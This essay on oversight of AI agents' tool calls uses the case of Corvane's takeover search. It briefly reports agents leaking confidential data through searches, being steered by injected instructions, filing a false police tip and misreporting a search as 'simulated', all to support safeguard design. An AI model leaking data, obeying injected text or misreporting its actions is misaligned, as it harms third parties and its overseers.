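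Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in the same month. This voluntary guidance advises companies to consider whether an agent can reach sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible. It therefore treats access to confidential files as a risk even if the agent only runs searches. However, it mostly suggests human approval for actions that change things, such as deleting data, sending messages and making payments. A company that followed only those suggestions would have a person approve the enquiry form but not the search.

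### Safe completions and the reward for a good answer

A different approach to safety focuses on the answer rather than the request. Developers used to train models to judge whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse. This works badly when the same question could come from a harmless or a dangerous person. For example, someone who asks how much current will ignite a firework may be planning a display or a bomb, and the wording may not show which.

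OpenAI researchers proposed an alternative in August 2025, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They trained the model to give as much help as it safely could, whatever the user's intentions. It might explain how to handle fireworks safely but leave out the exact specifications for an igniter. During reinforcement learning, each answer received two scores between 0 and 1, and the reward was their product:

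reward = helpfulness × safety

A completely unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, but a refusal can get some if it points the user to a safer alternative. The researchers reported that models trained this way were more helpful, and safer on ambiguous requests. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5, and its 2025 Spec lists "refusal or safe completion" as the possible responses to certain harmful instructions.

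The formula can miss a harmful call if a developer applies it to an agent and scores only the final answer. Suppose Corvane's agent can either name Tarnfield in its searches and give an answer with a helpfulness of 0.9, or look up only the general merger thresholds and give one with a helpfulness of 0.7. Both answers are completely safe to read, so the rewards are 0.9 and 0.7, and training favours the search that reveals the secret.

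Adding a third score for what the calls revealed would change this. If the search that names Tarnfield scores 0.2 and the general search scores 1, the rewards become 0.18 and 0.7. These numbers are invented, but the leakage penalty that Gurung and colleagues added in MosaicLeaks had a similar effect. Such a reward would still be based on the model's output, because the model writes its tool calls too.

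OpenAI has since put more emphasis on actions. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that its models need to understand people's intentions and values because they "take more consequential actions in the world". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company has been exploring new training methods for this and plans to share results later.

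### Arguments for judging only the answer

Most searches are harmless, so checking all of them produces many false alarms. Suppose one search in 1,000 reveals something damaging, and the check is as accurate as Claude Code's classifier was on attempts to send data out and on ordinary calls. Out of 100,000 searches, it would stop 94 of the 100 damaging ones and about 400 harmless ones, or about four harmless searches for every disclosure prevented.

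That is a good argument against blocking every flagged search, but an operator has other options. Software could remove a name from the query and send the rest, or ask the user about that one search. Most of the 400 false alarms would then cause a slightly worse search or a few seconds' delay. The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what information the agent has. An agent that answers questions about public transport hardly needs a check, while Corvane's acquisition team might accept four false alarms to keep one takeover secret.

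Searching also improves answers. A model that avoids it has to rely on its training, which may be out of date, so it may give a patient the wrong dose or miss a change in the law. Such a model isn't necessarily safer either, as Mistral-7B's harmful answers showed. A policy that penalised every call equally would encourage models to avoid searching. Penalising only the private information in a call would leave them free to search for everything else.

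The most serious objection to blocking queries about dangerous topics is that it would hinder people whose work involves those topics. A doctor may need to know the fatal dose of a drug, a journalist may investigate how traffickers recruit children, and a security researcher may look up how an attack works. A filter would stop all three before the agent had read anything. A policy that restricted only the answer would let the agent read the sources and then leave out the few details that would help an attacker.

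This objection is right about dangerous topics. What an agent reads about a poison can't help a poisoner until the agent passes it on, so the answer is a sensible place for the check. But a query sends information to people who may never see the answer, and a check on that information doesn't need to depend on how disturbing the topic is. It could let the doctor search for a fatal dose but remove the patient's name. It could also keep the journalist's query from naming a confidential source alongside the document that source leaked.

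### Arguments for judging each call as an act

A disclosure is usually permanent, as Corvane's search and the leaked ChatGPT prompts show, which is a reason to check a call before it goes out. How strict the check should be depends on how much harm the call could do. A query about tomorrow's weather also stays in a log, but it doesn't need a strict check because disclosing it is harmless.

Recipients of a tool call did not agree to take part in the user's conversation. They have usually invited similar contact, since search engines are built to take queries and public websites are open to visitors. But they haven't invited fabricated evidence in a murder case or hundreds of thank-you emails, and Amazon had expressly told Perplexity to keep its agent out. An agent can therefore treat a normal visit to a public page as welcome, but it shouldn't assume the same about forms and messages.

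The person harmed by a tool call is often someone other than the recipient. When Copilot sends a coworker's name to Bing, the risk falls on the coworker, who hasn't consented to it. A user can accept risks to their own privacy, but that doesn't settle whether they may accept the same risks for a colleague or patient.

Refusing after a tool call does not undo the harm the call caused, but it may prevent further harm, and sometimes the agent could not have known earlier that it should refuse. Suppose a user asks an agent to find an old school friend's address, and the search turns up a court order forbidding the user to contact that person. The agent should stop there, but the search was reasonable when the agent made it. A fair policy would judge a call by what the agent knew at the time. This standard allows for cases where the agent searches first and is right to refuse afterward, but it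 does not excuse a search made after a refusal.

### Four policies applied to two questions

Marta, an invented user, has a father with Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. Each of his children has a 50 percent chance of developing it. She asks an assistant whether to take the genetic test before or after applying for life insurance, because some insurers ask about earlier tests. The assistant could search the web, open a patient charity's website and fill in a clinic's contact form. The table compares her case with Corvane's.

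| Policy | Corvane's merger question | Marta's question about testing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only the answer | Withholds legal advice the agent may not give, after the search has named Tarnfield | Withholds bad medical advice, after the search company and the charity have received the requests | No delay before the research starts |
| Confirm calls that write | Stops an unwanted enquiry to the competition authority, but not the search | Stops a form with her name and family history, but not a search containing the same details | A few interruptions |
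| Check every outgoing call | Stops the search if the check recognises that the takeover is secret | Stops a search that joins her name to the disease, but may stop harmless ones too | A delay for each call, and false alarms |
| Limit what data may leave | Stops any search with Tarnfield's name, if someone has listed it as confidential | Removes her name, employer and town, and lets the rest of the search go ahead | Setting the limits, and tasks that need the forbidden data |

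Limits on outgoing data protect Marta much better than they protect Corvane. Her secret is the link between herself and the disease, and the search doesn't need to identify her. Thousands of people look up Huntington's tests, so a query without identifying details reveals little, unless it comes from her own network address or asks for clinics near her home. Corvane's secret is part of the question it needs to search for, so it can't leave the secret out.

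Instead of sending the full query or refusing, Corvane's agent could search for the merger thresholds in each country and let the employee compare them with Tarnfield's sales, which Corvane might have in a commercial database. This applies the idea of a safe completion to a tool call, since the agent does as much of the research as it can without revealing the secret. The employee has to do a little more work. If that isn't practical, the agent can ask once whether it may name Tarnfield in a search, and explain who will receive the query.

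Asking users to confirm tool calls that write data suits forms, payments and messages, which are rare enough that users might read the prompts. It would have caught the false police tip if a person had been watching the test. If users also had to confirm every search, they would soon approve prompts automatically, as Anthropic found its testers doing. OpenAI similarly warns against a scope so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming everything.

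Checking every call makes the most sense for an agent that holds confidential material or reads untrusted pages, because a user can't predict what an injected instruction will make it send. For most other agents, a short list of private details the agent must not send, plus confirmation before it sends messages or submits forms, would prevent more harm with less trouble. Every agent still needs a check on its answer, because none of these policies would stop it from giving the user dangerous advice.

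An operator also has to decide who may grant exceptions. The employee could approve a search for Tarnfield, but the secret belongs to Corvane and perhaps to Tarnfield's owners. Under OpenAI's chain of command, Corvane's instructions as the developer outrank the employee's, so Corvane can reserve that decision for its legal team. Marta should usually be able to decide for herself because she is the main person at risk in her case. But her father's diagnosis is partly his secret, which is a reason to leave his name out even if she doesn't mind.

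### What to tell the user when the agent declines

If Corvane's agent searches for Tarnfield and then refuses without mentioning the search, the employee will reasonably assume that nothing happened. They may try the same question in another assistant and disclose the name a second time. If they knew about the search, they could tell Corvane's lawyers, who might have to warn Tarnfield's owners.

The refusal should therefore include a short record of what the agent has already sent. For example, the agent could write, "I can't advise on this. Before declining, I searched the web for 'Tarnfield Instruments merger notification threshold' and opened Tarnfield's annual report. I can't withdraw those requests." If the agent contacted nobody, it should tell the user that too.

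Existing rules support parts of this. OpenAI's suggested precautions for irreversible actions include documenting what the agent did and how to reverse it or limit the damage. Cornelißen reports that the 2026 Spec requires the model to answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately, and forbids it from claiming to have deleted or forgotten something if it doesn't know. But a user who doesn't know that a search took place won't think to ask about it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be open about declining, even if it keeps its reasons private, but this doesn't clearly extend to tool calls it has already made.

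Software should write this record from the log of calls, because a model's account of them may be wrong, as with Gemma's "simulated" search. The record should also distinguish requests that left the system from those that a check blocked. A message like the one in OpenAI's sample code doesn't make that distinction.

A detailed notice has drawbacks. Someone probing the system for weaknesses could learn which calls get through. Marta might share her computer with her family, who could then read her searches in the notice. A long list of routine page visits would also make the important one harder to find. An interface could show how many outside services received something, flag any private details in the requests and show the exact text only when the user clicks. An operator that suspects an attack could send the full record to its security team instead.

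If an agent has submitted a form with false information, telling the user may not be enough, because the recipient needs a correction and the user may not know whom to contact. The operator has the record and should send the correction itself as soon as it discovers the mistake.

### Whether agents should identify themselves

A recipient that knows a request comes from an agent can refuse it, limit the number of requests or read a message more sceptically. It also knows whom to contact. The HTTP standard already provides for this, although it was written with search-engine crawlers in mind. Under it, programs should name themselves in the user-agent string, and automated ones should also send the email address of a person responsible for them, so that website owners can report problems.

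Companies that make agents have a commercial reason not to label them. A shop that can recognise agents could block those of its competitors, charge them more or show them different results. Perplexity's dispute with Amazon is partly about this power. But when an agent is hidden, the site's owner can't choose to treat it differently from a human customer, and may have good reasons to do so.

Identification can also reveal the user. If Tarnfield's access log contained "Corvane acquisition agent", Tarnfield would learn more from the label than from the visit. But a label doesn't have to name the user. It could identify the request as automated, name the company that runs the service and give an address for complaints. That company could trace the request to a customer if there were a serious problem. Marta could visit the charity's website through an agent labelled this way and remain anonymous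 to the charity. A provider's label would be more discreet for an agent that runs under the operator's own name, as Corvane's might.

Anyone can copy a text label, so a dishonest program could pose as a well-known agent. Digital signatures make this much harder. The agent's provider signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. ChatGPT's agent has signed its requests this way since 2025. A signature proves which service sent a request, but the service may still be doing something the website's owner dislikes.

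Labels in web requests mostly reach servers, not the people who read forms and emails. An officer in Philadelphia would probably never have seen a technical header attached to the false tip. An agent that writes to a person should therefore identify itself in the text and name someone who will answer complaints. The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Anthropic's constitution more narrowly forbids Claude from denying that it is an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but the recipient of a single email or completed form may never get the chance to ask.

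Knowing that the sender is an agent doesn't help much if nobody is responsible for it. Shambaugh could tell that MJ Rathbun was an agent, but he had no way to find the person who could switch it off.
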